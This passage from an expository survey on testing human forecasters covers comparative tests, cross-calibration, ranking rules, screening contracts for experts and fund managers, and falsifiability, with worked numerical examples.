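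The square-root calculation from Stewart's test gives an upper bound of (1 − d²)^(K/2) on the chance that Bob differs from Carol by at least d on K or more days and is still ahead. To bring this bound down to 5%, Alice needs 147 days of disagreement if d is 0.2, 597 days if d is 0.1, and 2,394 days if d is 0.05. So after 6,000 days there is at least a 95% chance that either Carol is ahead or Bob has been within 10 percentage points of her on more than 90% of the days.

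Bob can therefore win by staying close to the truth, through partial knowledge or luck. Alice then loses little by picking him, because his forecasts have nearly always been close to Carol's.

The theorem also assumes that Carol reports honestly, which she may not do if she only wants to win. Suppose the contest lasts one day, the true chance of rain is 0.7, and she expects Bob to say 0.75. If she says 0.7, she has a 30% chance of winning, because she wins only if the day is dry. If she says 0.8, her chance rises to 70%, because she then wins if it rains. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, find the same problem in ordinary forecasting competitions, which rank people by their total scores, and attribute it mainly to noise in the outcomes.

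### Sorting days by what both forecasters said

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, adapt calibration to test rivals against each other. Their test, *cross-calibration*, groups the days by the forecasts of everyone involved. If one forecaster puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% whenever another puts it at 30%, the frequency of rises on those occasions can't match both forecasts.

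In the test, forecasters announce one of several equal intervals. Here there are five intervals, written by their midpoints, so 0.7 stands for the range from 0.6 to 0.8:

| Carol's forecast | Bob's forecast | Days | Wet days | Frequency of rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 30 | 27 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 30 | 3 | 0.1 |

Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated when judged alone. It rained on 28 of the 40 days when Bob said 0.7 and on 12 of the 40 days when he said 0.3. It rained on 36 of the 40 days when Carol said 0.9 and on 4 of the 40 days when she said 0.1. But in every row of the joint record, the frequency of rain matches Carol's forecast and not Bob's. For example, it rained on only one of the ten days when Bob said 0.7 and Carol said 0.1.

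Feinberg and Stewart prove that an informed expert passes the infinite version of this test with probability one, whatever the other forecasters do. The expert needs to know each day's probability only when that day comes, so a meteorologist can rely on that morning's satellite pictures.

If an informed expert is present, then whatever strategy Bob chooses, he has any chance of passing only under a first-category set of processes, which is a small set in the topological sense. To pass alongside the expert, he has to announce the same interval as the expert or a neighbouring one on all but finitely many days. If he has any chance of doing so, then after some finite history he must be very likely to stay close to the truth forever, and few processes fit his strategy that well. As with the category tests, those few processes need not be improbable.

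Ordinary calibration already has this topological property against a forecaster who sticks to one false theory, but Bob can pass it by randomising. Randomising doesn't help him against cross-calibration when an informed expert is present. Finite versions of the test also work, though Feinberg and Stewart, unlike Al-Najjar and Weinstein, give no single time limit that covers every strategy and process.

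### When nobody is informed

Alice may be comparing two forecasters who both know nothing. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives an example in which the weather is a fair coin toss, one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. The likelihood ratio in favour of 60% typically reaches 20 in about six days. The ranking is correct, since 60% is closer to the true 50%, but Alice would be wrong to conclude that she has found an expert.

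Alice could instead use a test that can fail both forecasters. *Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) shows that uninformed forecasters can still pass such a test. As *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) summarises the result, two uninformed forecasters can pass independently even if Alice has infinite data.

For tests with a fixed deadline, an argument from game theory shows how this can happen. Suppose a test passes an informed expert with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the other forecaster does. The argument uses a game with four players. Two are uninformed forecasters, Bob and Carol, who each try to pass. The other two are adversaries, one choosing weather to make Bob fail and the other choosing weather to make Carol fail. If the forecasters round their forecasts to a finite list, the game is finite. By John Nash's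 theorem, it then has an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

In this equilibrium, Bob could announce the theory that is true of his adversary's lottery, so he passes with probability at least 1 − ε, minus a small loss from rounding. His adversary has already chosen the worst weather for him, so he does at least as well on every other sequence. The same reasoning applies to Carol, so if both use their equilibrium strategies, each is likely to pass whatever the weather. They need to anticipate each other's methods, but they can randomize independently.

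The argument fails if Carol is informed, because her forecasts then depend on the true process. Bob doesn't know that process, so he can't prepare for her forecasts as he could for those of a fixed method that doesn't depend on it.

The positive and negative results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Al-Najjar and Weinstein assume that one of the two forecasters is informed and that Alice knows this. Feinberg and Stewart's guarantee that Bob usually fails also needs an informed forecaster in the comparison. Olszewski and Sandroni drop the assumption that one forecaster is informed. Barreras and Riascos call this assumption strong, and in practice Alice often wants to find out whether it is true.

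Feinberg and Stewart's *strict* cross-calibration test partly solves the problem even if nobody is informed. It uses intervals that don't share endpoints, so two forecasters can pass together only if they eventually announce the same interval every day. Whatever strategies uninformed forecasters use, the weather sequences on which two or more of them have any chance of passing together form a first-category set. One of them may still pass, because if the others' strategies are fixed and he knows them, he faces an ordinary randomised calibration test, which he can manipulate.

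The strict test also fails some informed experts. If the chance of rain is 0.19, then 0.199, then 0.1999 and so on, the expert always announces the interval below 0.2, but the frequency of rain tends to 0.2, which belongs to the next interval. The test also requires the forecasters to randomise separately, because with a shared source of randomness they could act as one forecaster and pass together. An earlier version of *Testing Multiple Forecasters* adds that false experts can jointly manipulate tests that let them announce precise probabilities.

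### What a ranking can settle

Kavaler and Smorodinsky defend comparing experts even when Alice can't certify either of them. Someone who has to act must rely on some forecast, and if she dismisses her only expert, she has to fall back on her own beliefs, which may be worse. They look for a rule that divides Alice's confidence between two forecasters, with ranks that add up to 1, and set three conditions:

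- *Anonymity:* if the forecasters swap forecasts, they swap ranks.
- *Freedom from error:* if a forecaster's rank settles below ε, where ε is less than one half, the forecaster's own theory must have given such records at most ε/(1 − ε) times the probability that the rival's theory gave them.
- *Reasonableness:* if one theory gives an event sufficiently more probability than the other, the forecaster who announced it must have some chance, by that theory, of receiving a correspondingly high rank when the event happens.

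Essentially only one rule meets all three. It gives Carol the rank

(probability of the record under Carol's theory) / (sum of its probabilities under both theories).

Alice would arrive at the same number if she began by thinking the two theories equally likely to be true and updated by Bayes' rule. A likelihood ratio of 20 in Carol's favour gives Carol a rank of 20/21, or about 0.95. Any other anonymous and reasonable rule makes errors, unless it differs from this one only on records to which both forecasters give probability zero.

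Al-Najjar and Weinstein's rule violates the second condition because it gives full confidence to whoever is ahead, however small the lead. Suppose Carol correctly gives the first day a 10% chance of rain and Bob says 100%. If it rains that day, and both correctly forecast a 100% chance of rain every day afterwards, Bob stays ahead by a factor of ten forever. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's rule ranks Bob first with full confidence, while Kavaler and Smorodinsky's rule gives him 0.91 and Carol 0.09.

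No rule can always identify the informed expert. Suppose one theory gives a 50% chance of rain every day, and another differs only in giving 60% on the first day. After that day the ratio never changes, so the ranks stay at about 0.55 and 0.45 however long Alice waits. But if one forecaster says 50% every day and the other says 60%, Alice can tell from the long-run frequency of rain who is right, provided one of them is.

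Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that, for a given set of theories, some rule is certain to identify the informed expert in the long run if and only if every two theories in the set are *mutually singular*. This means that some event has probability 1 under one theory and 0 under the other. The condition is much easier to meet than Pomatto's condition for testing a single forecaster. Even a set of two theories can meet it, because Alice can compare two forecasters who announce different theories.

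Their earlier *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) considers a rule that either picks one of the two forecasters or returns "inconclusive". Alice can use cross-calibration this way by picking a forecaster only when the other fails. She will then never pick the wrong forecaster over an informed one, but she can miss obvious differences. If the intervals are 20 percentage points wide, forecasts of 45% and 55% count as the same, and Alice can't tell the two forecasters apart no matter how long the record is.

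### When only the chosen action's result is visible

Many people who claim expertise make decisions but never state probabilities. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a decision maker who chooses an action each period and an adviser who recommends one, such as a government and an opposition. Alice, who has to pick one of them, sees both the action and the recommendation, but only the action's result. Either the decision maker or the adviser knows everything the other knows and has extra information that would lead to better decisions. Both care only about being picked.

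Babichenko focuses on *scoring tests*, which give each period a number based on the two choices and the visible result. Alice picks the decision maker if the long-run average of these numbers is positive and the adviser if it is negative. She decides in advance who wins a tie.

If the decision maker and the adviser choose simultaneously, a scoring test can identify which of them is better informed. When there are two possible actions, the score is the result if their choices match and the negative of the result if they differ, and the decision maker wins ties. The decision maker therefore tries to match the adviser's choice, while the adviser tries to avoid a match.

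Suppose a safe action always yields 2, and a risky one yields 1 or 3 with equal probability. If both knew the risky result, the decision maker could keep the expected score at zero by choosing the safe action with probability 1/3 when the risky result is 1, and 3/5 when it is 3. A decision maker who knows the result can do this against any adviser and wins the tie. If only the adviser knows the result, the decision maker has to use one probability x for both cases. The adviser can then hold the expected score to

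−½ × (|3x − 1| + |5x − 3|),

which is at most −0.4, whatever x is. Alice therefore picks the adviser.

This test encourages bad decisions. Suppose everyone knows that one action yields 9 and the other yields 1. In equilibrium, the decision maker takes the better action only 10% of the time and gets an average of 1.8. Babichenko proves that, with two actions, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed person can guarantee more than half of the welfare the decision maker could otherwise achieve, and choosing at random already guarantees half.

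The proof shows that the test can tell the two people apart only if the strategy of the person who wins ties changes when the best action changes. With two actions, this forces both people to randomise even when they know which action is better, which leaves the public worse off.

No scoring test works in general if one person chooses after seeing the other's choice. For example, an opposition may know that the government was wrong to reject a risky project, but nobody will see how the project would have turned out. A test can work when one action is safe, the other is risky and the adviser speaks first. Alice then scores only the periods in which the decision maker takes the risky action. She knows what the safe action would have yielded, so she can measure how much better or worse the adviser's recommendation was than the alternative.

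More complicated tests can avoid the loss of welfare when the choices are simultaneous. Alice can compare the two people only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward good results in the other periods. The comparison then uses 100 of the first 10,000 periods. She can identify the better-informed person with probability as close to 1 as she likes, while the share of periods with distorted decisions shrinks to zero.

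This does not help when the decision maker moves first. Suppose the decision maker has a signal about the risky action that is right 75% of the time, and always takes the action it favours. An adviser who also knows the risky action's true result whenever the signal favours the safe action is better informed. But the decision maker takes the safe action in those cases, so Alice never sees the result that the adviser knew. An adviser with no information of their own can infer the signal from the decision maker's choice, invent the rest at random and produce a record that looks the same.

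Alice can solve the problem by asking both people to forecast the result of the action that the decision maker takes. If the adviser doesn't know which action that will be, the adviser gives a forecast for each possible action. Alice then compares their average squared errors on the actions taken, so she doesn't need the results of the rejected actions, which she never sees. The better-informed person has the lower average in the long run.

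## Paying forecasters so that only informed ones accept

Alice can offer Bob a contract instead of a test. The contract sets who pays whom, and how much, depending on his forecasts and the weather, and Bob decides whether to sign. If an informed expert would accept the terms and an uninformed forecaster would decline them, Alice learns before the first day whether Bob is informed. Economists call this a screening contract. Insurers do the same when they offer a cheap policy with a large deductible, which appeals mostly to careful drivers.

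### What a proper score pays for

Suppose Alice pays Bob 1 minus the squared error of his forecast. This squared error, the Brier score, is proper, so Bob expects to earn the most by reporting what he believes. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount doesn't change that. An expert who knows that the chance of rain is 90% expects to earn 0.91.

But Bob can earn 0.75 for certain by saying 50%, and someone in a desert who forecasts a dry day every day earns almost 1 without any expertise. Like the Brier score, the payment depends partly on how predictable the weather is.

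That part cancels when two forecasters answer the same question, so Foster and Vohra recommend proper scores for comparing them. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 60% beats one who says 50% by an average of 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, however noisy the weather is.

### A reward and a penalty

In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni turn a test into a contract. Bob receives a reward worth u for handing over a theory and pays a penalty worth d if the test later rejects it. Suppose u is 1, d is 10, and the test passes informed experts with probability 95%. An informed expert then expects a net payoff of at least 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and accepts the contract.

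If Bob can manipulate the test with the same probability, he fails at most 5% of the time on every sequence. His expected payoff is then at least 0.5, so he too accepts, even if he considers only the worst case. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it lowers the expert's guarantee as much as Bob's. With a penalty of 25, both fall to −0.25.

More elaborate payments have the same problem. In *Contracts and uncertainty*, Olszewski and Sandroni give an example of a contract for a single day, which includes these payments to the forecaster:

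| Announced chance of rain | Payment if wet | Payment if dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.35 | −1.15 |
| 100% | 1.1 | −0.4 |

An honest expert gains at least 0.1 on average, whatever the true chance of rain. Any fixed announcement loses money either when it rains or when it doesn't, but Bob can avoid an expected loss by tossing a coin to choose between announcing 0% and 100%. He then expects (1.1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.35 whether it rains or not, which is more than an honest expert expects when the true chance is 50%.

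Olszewski and Sandroni prove that under any contract of this kind, if every informed expert expects to gain at least some fixed positive amount, Bob can randomize his announcement so that he gains on average whatever the weather turns out to be. The proof is the minimax argument again, with Bob's expected gain in place of his chance of passing. They assume that experts are honest, that Alice will pay large amounts and that an uninformed Bob is extremely cautious. Screening fails even though all three assumptions should make it easier.

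Alice can use a non-manipulable test to deter an uninformed Bob if he is cautious and does not discount the future. Under the global category test, his worst case with the penalty of 10 is 1 − 10 = −9, so he declines. A less cautious Bob accepts whenever he thinks his chance of failing is below u/d, here 10%.

Bob's patience matters just as much. Suppose he values money 5% less for each year he has to wait, and the test passes experts with probability 99%. Olszewski and Sandroni's result on delaying rejection shows that he can keep his chance of being caught within 60 years at or below 1.1%. A penalty of 10 that is 60 years away is equivalent to a loss of only 0.46 today for him, so his expected gain is at least 0.43. Their theorem on contracts generalizes this. If payments are bounded and Bob discounts the future, Alice can't screen him even by asking for his whole theory.

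### Turning away experts who add little

Alice can screen Bob if she stops trying to attract every expert. Suppose she pays 1/4 minus the squared error, less a fee of 0.01. An expert who knows that the chance of rain is p, and says so, has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The expert's expected payment is therefore

1/4 − p(1 − p) − 0.01 = (p − 0.5)² − 0.01.

This is positive only if p is more than 0.1 away from 0.5.

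| Forecaster | Expected payment |
| --- | --- |
| Bob, saying 50% | −0.01 |
| Bob, tossing a coin between 20% and 80% | −0.10 |
| Expert who knows the chance is 55% | −0.0075 |
| Expert who knows the chance is 70% | 0.03 |
| Expert who knows the chance is 90% | 0.15 |

Bob can't avoid the loss by randomising. If he announces f, the average of his payments for a wet day and a dry day is −(f − 0.5)² − 0.01. This is negative for every f, so however he randomises, he loses on average in at least one kind of weather. His best choice is to say 50%, which loses him exactly the fee.

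The drawback is that an expert who knows that the chance is 55%, or exactly 50%, also declines. The contract pays only for differences from the default forecast of 50%, and this expert's forecast differs little or not at all.

Alice can also use a default other than 50%. In Stewart's example of a flood that everyone gives a 2% chance, she can pay Bob the squared error of a 2% forecast minus his squared error, less the fee. An expert who knows that the chance is 50% expects to gain 0.48² − 0.01 = 0.22. Experts who know that the chance is below 12% would decline this contract.

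Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues base their theory on this idea in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (2011). They argue that an expert who knows the true probabilities is not necessarily valuable, because Alice may have no use for that knowledge. They assume the expert's information always comes from a restricted set of distributions, and they give nearly tight conditions for screening that depend on whether the set is convex.

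If the set of permitted theories is closed (contains the limits of its members), Alice can screen if and only if the set is not convex. When it is not convex, some mixture Q of permitted theories is not permitted. Let r be the distance from Q to the nearest permitted theory. Alice uses Q as the default and charges a fee below r², so every expert with a permitted theory expects a profit. If the weather came from Q, Bob would expect a loss whatever he announced. Since Q is a mixture of permitted theories, he must also expect a loss under at least one of them.

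If the set is convex, it contains every mixture of its members, so some expert might know exactly what Alice would have assumed anyway. By the minimax argument, a contract that attracts every expert, including this one, also attracts Bob. For example, no contract can separate the experts from Bob if the permitted chances are all those between 30% and 70%.

Payments work with a much smaller gap between experts and Bob than a pass mark requires. Suppose Alice knows only that the chance of rain on the first day is either at most 25% or at least 75%. An expert can predict the likelier outcome and be right at least 75% of the time, while Bob can guarantee only 50%. That gap is too small for a reliable verdict. But if Alice pays 1 for a correct answer and charges 2 for a wrong one, an expert expects to gain at least 0.25, while the best Bob can guarantee is an expected loss of 0.5.

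All these contracts select forecasters by what they believe, so a confident amateur may accept them. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether it rains each day, but Bob is sure that the chance of rain is 70%. Under the contract with the fee of 0.01, he expects to gain 0.03 a day but loses 0.05 a day on average. When he signs on the first day, Alice learns only that he believes his forecast. She can eventually detect his ignorance from his losses, because he has only a 0.6% chance of being ahead after 100 days.

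### A rival as the default

Alice may not know what default to use, so Barreras and Riascos replace it with a second forecaster. Each forecaster receives the rival's squared error minus their own, plus a small bonus. An informed expert expects to receive at least the bonus, because the Brier score is proper.

Bob has to worry that his rival, Carol, is informed. Suppose he thinks the chance of rain could be 20% or 80%. If he says 50% and Carol knows the truth, he expects to lose 0.3² = 0.09 to her before the bonus. No other announcement, even one chosen at random, has a better worst case, so he declines if the bonus is 0.05.

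The bonus has to be less than a quarter of the squared distance between the two chances Bob finds plausible, here 0.36/4 = 0.09. In their proof, Barreras and Riascos set it at half the squared distance, which is too large. With a bonus of 0.18, Bob could say 50% and expect to earn at least 0.09.

Unlike in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test, Alice doesn't need to know that one of the forecasters is informed, and a single day is enough. She also takes no risk herself. If both forecasters sign, one's gain from the comparison is the other's loss, so she pays at most two bonuses. She does need to know which chances Bob finds plausible, and Barreras and Riascos suggest asking him for two of them.

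The method also works for partial knowledge. If one forecaster knows the chance of rain to within 5 percentage points and another to within 20, a bonus of 0.01 attracts only the better informed one, because 0.01 lies between 0.05² = 0.0025 and 0.2² = 0.04.

The scheme deters an uninformed Bob only if he fears that his rival, Carol, is informed. If both are uninformed and say 50%, each collects a bonus. With a bonus of 0.05, a Bob who simply maximizes his expected payoff accepts if he thinks that an uninformed Carol would also say 50% and that the chance of her being informed is below 0.05/0.09, or about 56%.

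### Paying for better decisions

A contract based on squared error can turn away an expert whose forecast would help Alice. Suppose she can hire a tent for 52, which saves her 100 if it rains, and she would otherwise do without it. An expert who knows that the chance of rain is 55% could improve her expected result by 3, but the contract built around 50% excludes this expert because 55% is too close to 50%. Alice could instead pay the forecaster a tenth of whatever she gains by acting on the forecast, and charge a tenth of whatever she loses. The expert then expects to earn 0.3. If Bob forecasts anything above 52%, he must pay 5.2 if it doesn't rain. If he forecasts less, Alice still doesn't hire the tent, so he earns nothing.

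Olszewski and Pęski (2011), in *The Principal-Agent Approach to Testing Experts*, develop this approach for a long relationship and give up on finding out whether Bob is informed. They want Alice to do almost as well with an informed expert as if the expert were always honest and took only the going wage. With an uninformed forecaster, she should do almost as well as if she had hired nobody. Their contract works as follows, where w is what the forecaster could earn elsewhere in each period:

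1. The forecaster chooses a grace period of any length, during which Alice can't dismiss him.
2. After that, she dismisses him for good as soon as the average gain from acting on his forecasts, over all periods so far, no longer exceeds w.
3. While he works for her, she pays him w plus a small share of the gain above w.

If w is 1, the share is 1%, and an expert's forecasts gain an average of 6 per period, Alice pays the expert an average of 1.05 per period and keeps 4.95. The share gives the expert a reason to be honest, and the choice of grace period protects good forecasters whose work takes a long time to produce gains. Bob may well sign the contract, but he can stay only as long as his forecasts are worth his wage.

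This doesn't contradict the theorem that Alice can't screen. Olszewski and Pęski point out that the theorem requires a contract to be profitable even for experts whose forecasts never change what Alice does. Their own contract pays only for useful forecasts, and it pays Bob too if his happen to be useful.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because both parties care only about their average payoff over an infinite future. Bob could choose a grace period of a thousand years and give terrible advice throughout, and the losses would not affect that average. Olszewski and Pęski prove that if future payoffs are discounted at any fixed rate and the forecasts can be of some use, no set of contracts achieves both aims as closely as Alice might like. If the relationship lasts only one period, a large share gives an informed expert too much of the gain, while a small share leaves Alice with most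 of the loss if an ignorant forecaster accepts.

When the parties are very patient, the outcome depends on whether Alice can rehire a forecaster after a break. Olszewski and Pęski illustrate this with a two-day example in which acting on a forecast gains 6 if it is right and loses 12 if it is wrong, and w is 1. One expert knows that the first day is equally likely to be wet or dry, and that the second day will certainly be wet if the first is wet, but is equally likely to be wet or dry if the first is dry. Ideally, this expert would work only on the second day, and only after a wet first day.

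If the expert has to start on the first day or not at all, Alice must pay almost nothing when that day is dry, to protect herself from Bob. To make up for that risk, she has to pay 3 when it is wet. But then another expert, who knows that both days will be wet, can take the same contract and collect 3 for work worth 2 elsewhere. Alice avoids this problem if she can wait until the second day to hire. Olszewski and Pęski prove that contracts with breaks can come as close as she likes to achieving both aims, if the parties are patient enough.

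They also describe a simpler arrangement. Bob makes a recommendation every day, but Alice pays him only when she follows it. She can choose at random between following and ignoring him, using a regret-minimising rule that sets the odds by how well each option has done so far. Such rules go back to James Hannan's work in 1957. In the long run, she does as well as if she had picked the better option from the start. With a standard rule and daily payoffs that vary within a range of 1, her expected shortfall after 10,000 days is at most 0.006 a day. She doesn't need to know anything about the weather or estimate how patient Bob is.

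### When the forecaster can't pay

Most of these contracts require the forecaster to pay when he does badly. If Bob has no money, or the law protects him from having to pay, he has nothing to lose by signing. Economists call this limited liability.

Having to give up other paid work can deter ignorant forecasters in place of a penalty. If Alice adds 0.76 to the contract with the fee of 0.01, she again pays 1 minus the squared error, which is never negative. If a forecaster has to turn down other work worth 0.76 to take the job, the same people accept as before. An expert who knows that the chance is 90% expects 0.91 and accepts, while Bob, who can guarantee only 0.75, declines. The screening fails if Bob has no other work. Olszewski and Pęski's contract doesn't depend on his having any, because Alice is safe even if he signs. Chassang (2011), in *Calibrated Incentive Contracts*, classes Olszewski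 and Pęski's contracts as high-liability, but if the share is small enough, none of their payments is negative. In the example with a share of 1%, even a loss of 12 leaves the forecaster with 0.87 for that period.

Limited liability can do a lot of harm in fund management. Foster and Vohra describe how managers can use derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding a risk of very large losses. Suppose the safe rate of return is zero, and a manager with no skill runs a $100 million fund and receives 20% of any profit. Each year he makes a fair bet that earns 11.1% with probability 90% and loses everything with probability 10%. He has a 59% chance of earning 11.1% every year for five years. In the first year, his expected fee is 0.9 × $2.22 million = $2 million, and his investors' expected loss is the same amount.

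Foster and Vohra note that financial economists have proposed performance measures that a manager can't manipulate. These measures resemble proper scores in that an uninformed manager can't expect to benefit by departing from a benchmark portfolio. But a measure calculated from past returns can't show a collapse that hasn't happened yet.

Alice could demand a deposit that the manager forfeits if the fund collapses. To cancel the gambler's expected fee of $2 million, a deposit that he loses with probability 10% has to be $20 million. A skilled manager who reliably earns 11.1% would never forfeit it. But he could have earned $2.22 million a year by investing the $20 million himself, which is as much as his whole fee. If Alice lets managers keep the deposit in the fund, the skilled manager loses nothing, but the gambler is no longer deterred, because his deposit is now part of a fair bet and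 he still expects his fee.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young described the general problem in a 2010 paper. Chassang explains that in their setting it is impossible to reward skilled managers while screening out unskilled ones, because managers can invest their own savings at the same return they earn for the fund. A skilled manager therefore values money today much more than money later, and won't tie up enough of it to deter unskilled managers.

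Chassang gets a better result by assuming instead that managers can't save privately and that they value income equally in every period. He starts with a contract that pays the manager a fixed share of the difference between the returns on the manager's investments and on a default portfolio. If the share is 20% and the manager beats the default by $5 million, he receives $1 million. If he falls $5 million short the next year, he owes $1 million. Limited liability would let him keep the first $1 million without paying anything back, so he could earn money from ups and downs that leave Alice no better off.

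To prevent this, Chassang's contracts adjust the manager's pay and the share of Alice's money he invests according to his record. They resemble the *high-watermark* contracts common at hedge funds, under which a manager who has lost money must make up the loss before earning another performance fee. Alice never charges the manager and never pays him more than she has at the end of a period. Over a long enough time, his total pay still stays close to the agreed share of what he has gained for her, whatever he does and however the markets behave. A version with penalties leads uninformed managers to decline the contract.

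Alice needs no theory of the market for this, but she does need to know what the default portfolio would have earned. The contract also gives a manager reason to gather more information. Alice invests a fixed new amount every period, so a collapse costs her one period's stake rather than everything she has built up. *Calibrated Incentive Contracts, Supplementary Material* (Chassang 2013) extends the analysis to parties who discount the future and to managers who are not fully rational. The assumption about private saving is harder to defend for hedge funds, whose managers can often invest their own money alongside their clients'. It suits a salaried forecaster better, since knowing the chance of rain rarely gives anyone a way to earn the same return on their savings.

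## What passing a test shows about a theory

People count a passed test in a theory's favour because the theory could have failed it. Karl Popper made this idea famous in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1935), where he argued that scientific statements are those that data could refute. His standard example was "All swans are white", which one swan of another colour refutes but no number of white swans can prove. American courts use the idea too. A federal judge relied largely on it when he ruled against a 1981 Arkansas law on teaching creation science. It is also part of the Daubert standard of 1993, which judges use to decide whether to admit expert testimony.

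Popper knew that probabilities fit badly into this scheme. If Bob gives rain a 30% chance, neither a wet day nor a dry one contradicts him. Statistical tests therefore treat very unlikely events as if they were impossible, a principle Antoine Augustin Cournot stated in 1843. In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) return to Popper's strict criterion and ask whether it would protect Alice from an uninformed Bob.

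### Refutable theories that data hardly ever refute

A theory is *falsifiable* if, after every finite history, it gives probability zero to some finite run of further outcomes. Alice pays Bob a reward worth u for a falsifiable theory, and he pays a penalty worth d if anything happens that his theory ruled out. For each theory he might choose, some sequence of weather would refute it. So if d is larger than u and Bob judges his options by their worst case, he would never hand over a theory picked without randomising.

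Suppose Alice draws one ball from an urn with ten colours, and Bob has to declare one colour impossible. An expert who has seen the contents would name the rarest colour, which comes up at most 10% of the time. Bob names a colour at random and is wrong exactly 10% of the time, whatever the urn contains. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 8, each has an expected payoff of at least 0.2. Alice gains nothing by demanding three impossible colours, because that raises both Bob's risk and the expert's worst-case risk to 30%.

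On a long record Bob can do much better than 10%. He divides the days into blocks of 10, 11, 12 days and so on, tosses a coin for each day, and predicts that the weather in each block will not exactly match that block's tosses. Otherwise his theory treats the weather as fair coin tosses. The theory is falsifiable, because the weather could always match the tosses in the next block. But the chance of a match is 1/1,024 in the first block, 1/2,048 in the second, and so on, which adds up to about 0.2%. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 100, his expected payoff is at least 0.8 for every sequence of weather. If Alice raises the penalty to 10,000, he can start with blocks of 20 days and expect at least 0.98.

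A scientist who wants to find out whether a theory is false still needs a theory that data can contradict, and Olszewski and Sandroni do not conclude that falsifiability is useless. The criterion fails when Alice uses it to judge someone who chose a theory in order to pass her test.

### Rewarding success and punishing failure

They then compare two kinds of contract. Under a *verification contract*, Bob receives any payment made after the data come in, as a reward when the theory agrees with the data. Under a *refutation contract*, Bob makes any such payment, as a penalty when the theory disagrees with the data. Either kind may also include an initial payment in either direction.

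No verification contract can screen out an uninformed Bob if payments are bounded and those in the distant future are small. Such contracts also give him no reason to learn anything. Suppose Alice pays Bob 1 if the data fall in a set to which his theory assigned probability 0.95. An expert who knows the true probabilities expects to receive 0.95, and an uninformed Bob can guarantee himself an expected payment as close to 0.95 as he likes by randomising over theories. If learning the true probabilities would cost him 0.01, he is better off staying ignorant.

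Some refutation contracts do screen out ignorant experts. Olszewski and Sandroni build one around Popper's swans. Alice pays Bob 0.02 for any theory, then calculates a number m such that, under the theory, there is at most a 1% chance that the first m swans are all white and a swan of another colour appears later. Bob pays 1 if that happens. If his theory gives each swan a 90% chance of being white, m is 44; if the chance is 50%, m is 7. An informed expert expects to gain at least 0.01. If Bob is ignorant, he can choose at random among as many theories as he likes, but each has a finite m, so a long enough run of white swans followed by a black one will refute his choice with probability at least 99%. In the worst case he expects to lose at least 0.97, so he declines the contract.

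Popper's criterion also leads to a refutation contract, but it fails to deter Bob because he decides which outcomes would refute his theory. He can pick them at random so that the actual weather is unlikely to be among them. In the swan contract, Alice chooses the kind of event, and Bob's theory determines only how long the run of white swans has to be. The global category test applies the same idea around every sequence in a reference list.

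Olszewski and Sandroni regard this as a new argument for Popper's view that refutation is a better guide to research than verification. The argument concerns what is possible in principle, because the swan contract, like the one based on the global category test, deters Bob only if he is patient and very cautious.

### An expert who can find out more

In these models, the informed expert knows the true probabilities and can learn nothing further before announcing a theory. For an urn with ten equally common colours, this knowledge doesn't help the expert under Alice's contract, because the expert can't name an impossible colour any more safely than Bob can. In 2023, Mark Whitmeyer and Kun Zhang let the informed expert acquire more information, and found that falsifiability can then expose worthless theories.

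In the urn example, suppose Alice has drawn the ball but not yet shown it, the reward is 1 and the penalty is 12. Bob's expected payoff is 1 − 12 × 0.1 = −0.2, so he declines. The expert can pay 0.3 for a measurement that reveals whether the ball has one of the five light colours or one of the five dark ones. The expert can then rule out a colour from the wrong group at no risk and earn a net 0.7. If Bob has no access to the measurement, only the expert accepts the contract.

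Here the contract rewards the ability to improve on the odds, which is different from knowing them. An honest expert who knows the contents of the urn but can learn nothing more declines the contract, as Bob does. Alice also has to demand a theory that rules out a good deal. If she asks only that it be falsifiable on a long record, Bob can still protect himself with his random strings, which bring his risk as close to zero as he needs for any fixed penalty.

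### Refutations that someone can check

Data may contradict a theory without anyone being able to show it. *Tractable Falsifiability* (Gradwohl and Shmaya, 2015) compares the situation to a court case in which a plaintiff presents evidence and argues that it contradicts a theory. Because the court has limited time, the paper calls a theory *tractably falsifiable* only if, whenever observations contradict it, there is a short proof of the contradiction. A proof is short if its length and the time needed to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the amount of evidence. The definition does not limit the time needed to find the proof.

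The main examples come from the economics of choice. One theory holds that a shopper ranks all products and always buys the highest-ranked one on offer. If she picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, those three choices refute the theory, and anyone can check them in seconds. Any set of choices that contradicts the theory contains a cycle like this one.

Under another theory, the shopper has two rankings, and each choice need only be the best on offer under at least one of them. A plaintiff could refute this theory by going through every pair of rankings, but for 20 products there are about 3 × 10³⁶ pairs. Gradwohl and Shmaya show that some contradictions of the theory have no short proof unless NP = coNP. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof, and coNP is the class in which every "no" answer has one. Most computer scientists believe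 the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. More theories qualify if the court may question the plaintiff, as the verifier questions the prover in an interactive proof.

Under this definition, a theory consists only of its predictions about things everyone observes in the same way. Gradwohl and Shmaya think this suits economics, where choices and prices mean the same under every theory, but not physics, where the meaning of quantities such as weight and time depends on the theory.

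Their demand rules out tests like Dekel and Feinberg's, whose verdict nobody can work out even for a fair coin and a simple weather pattern. Fortnow and Vohra's tests satisfy it, because they run in polynomial time and anyone can repeat the calculation. But the demand does not stop an ignorant Bob from passing. A plaintiff can refute his theory of forbidden strings by pointing to a block in which the forbidden string occurred. That proof is short, but the plaintiff will almost never have such a block to point to.

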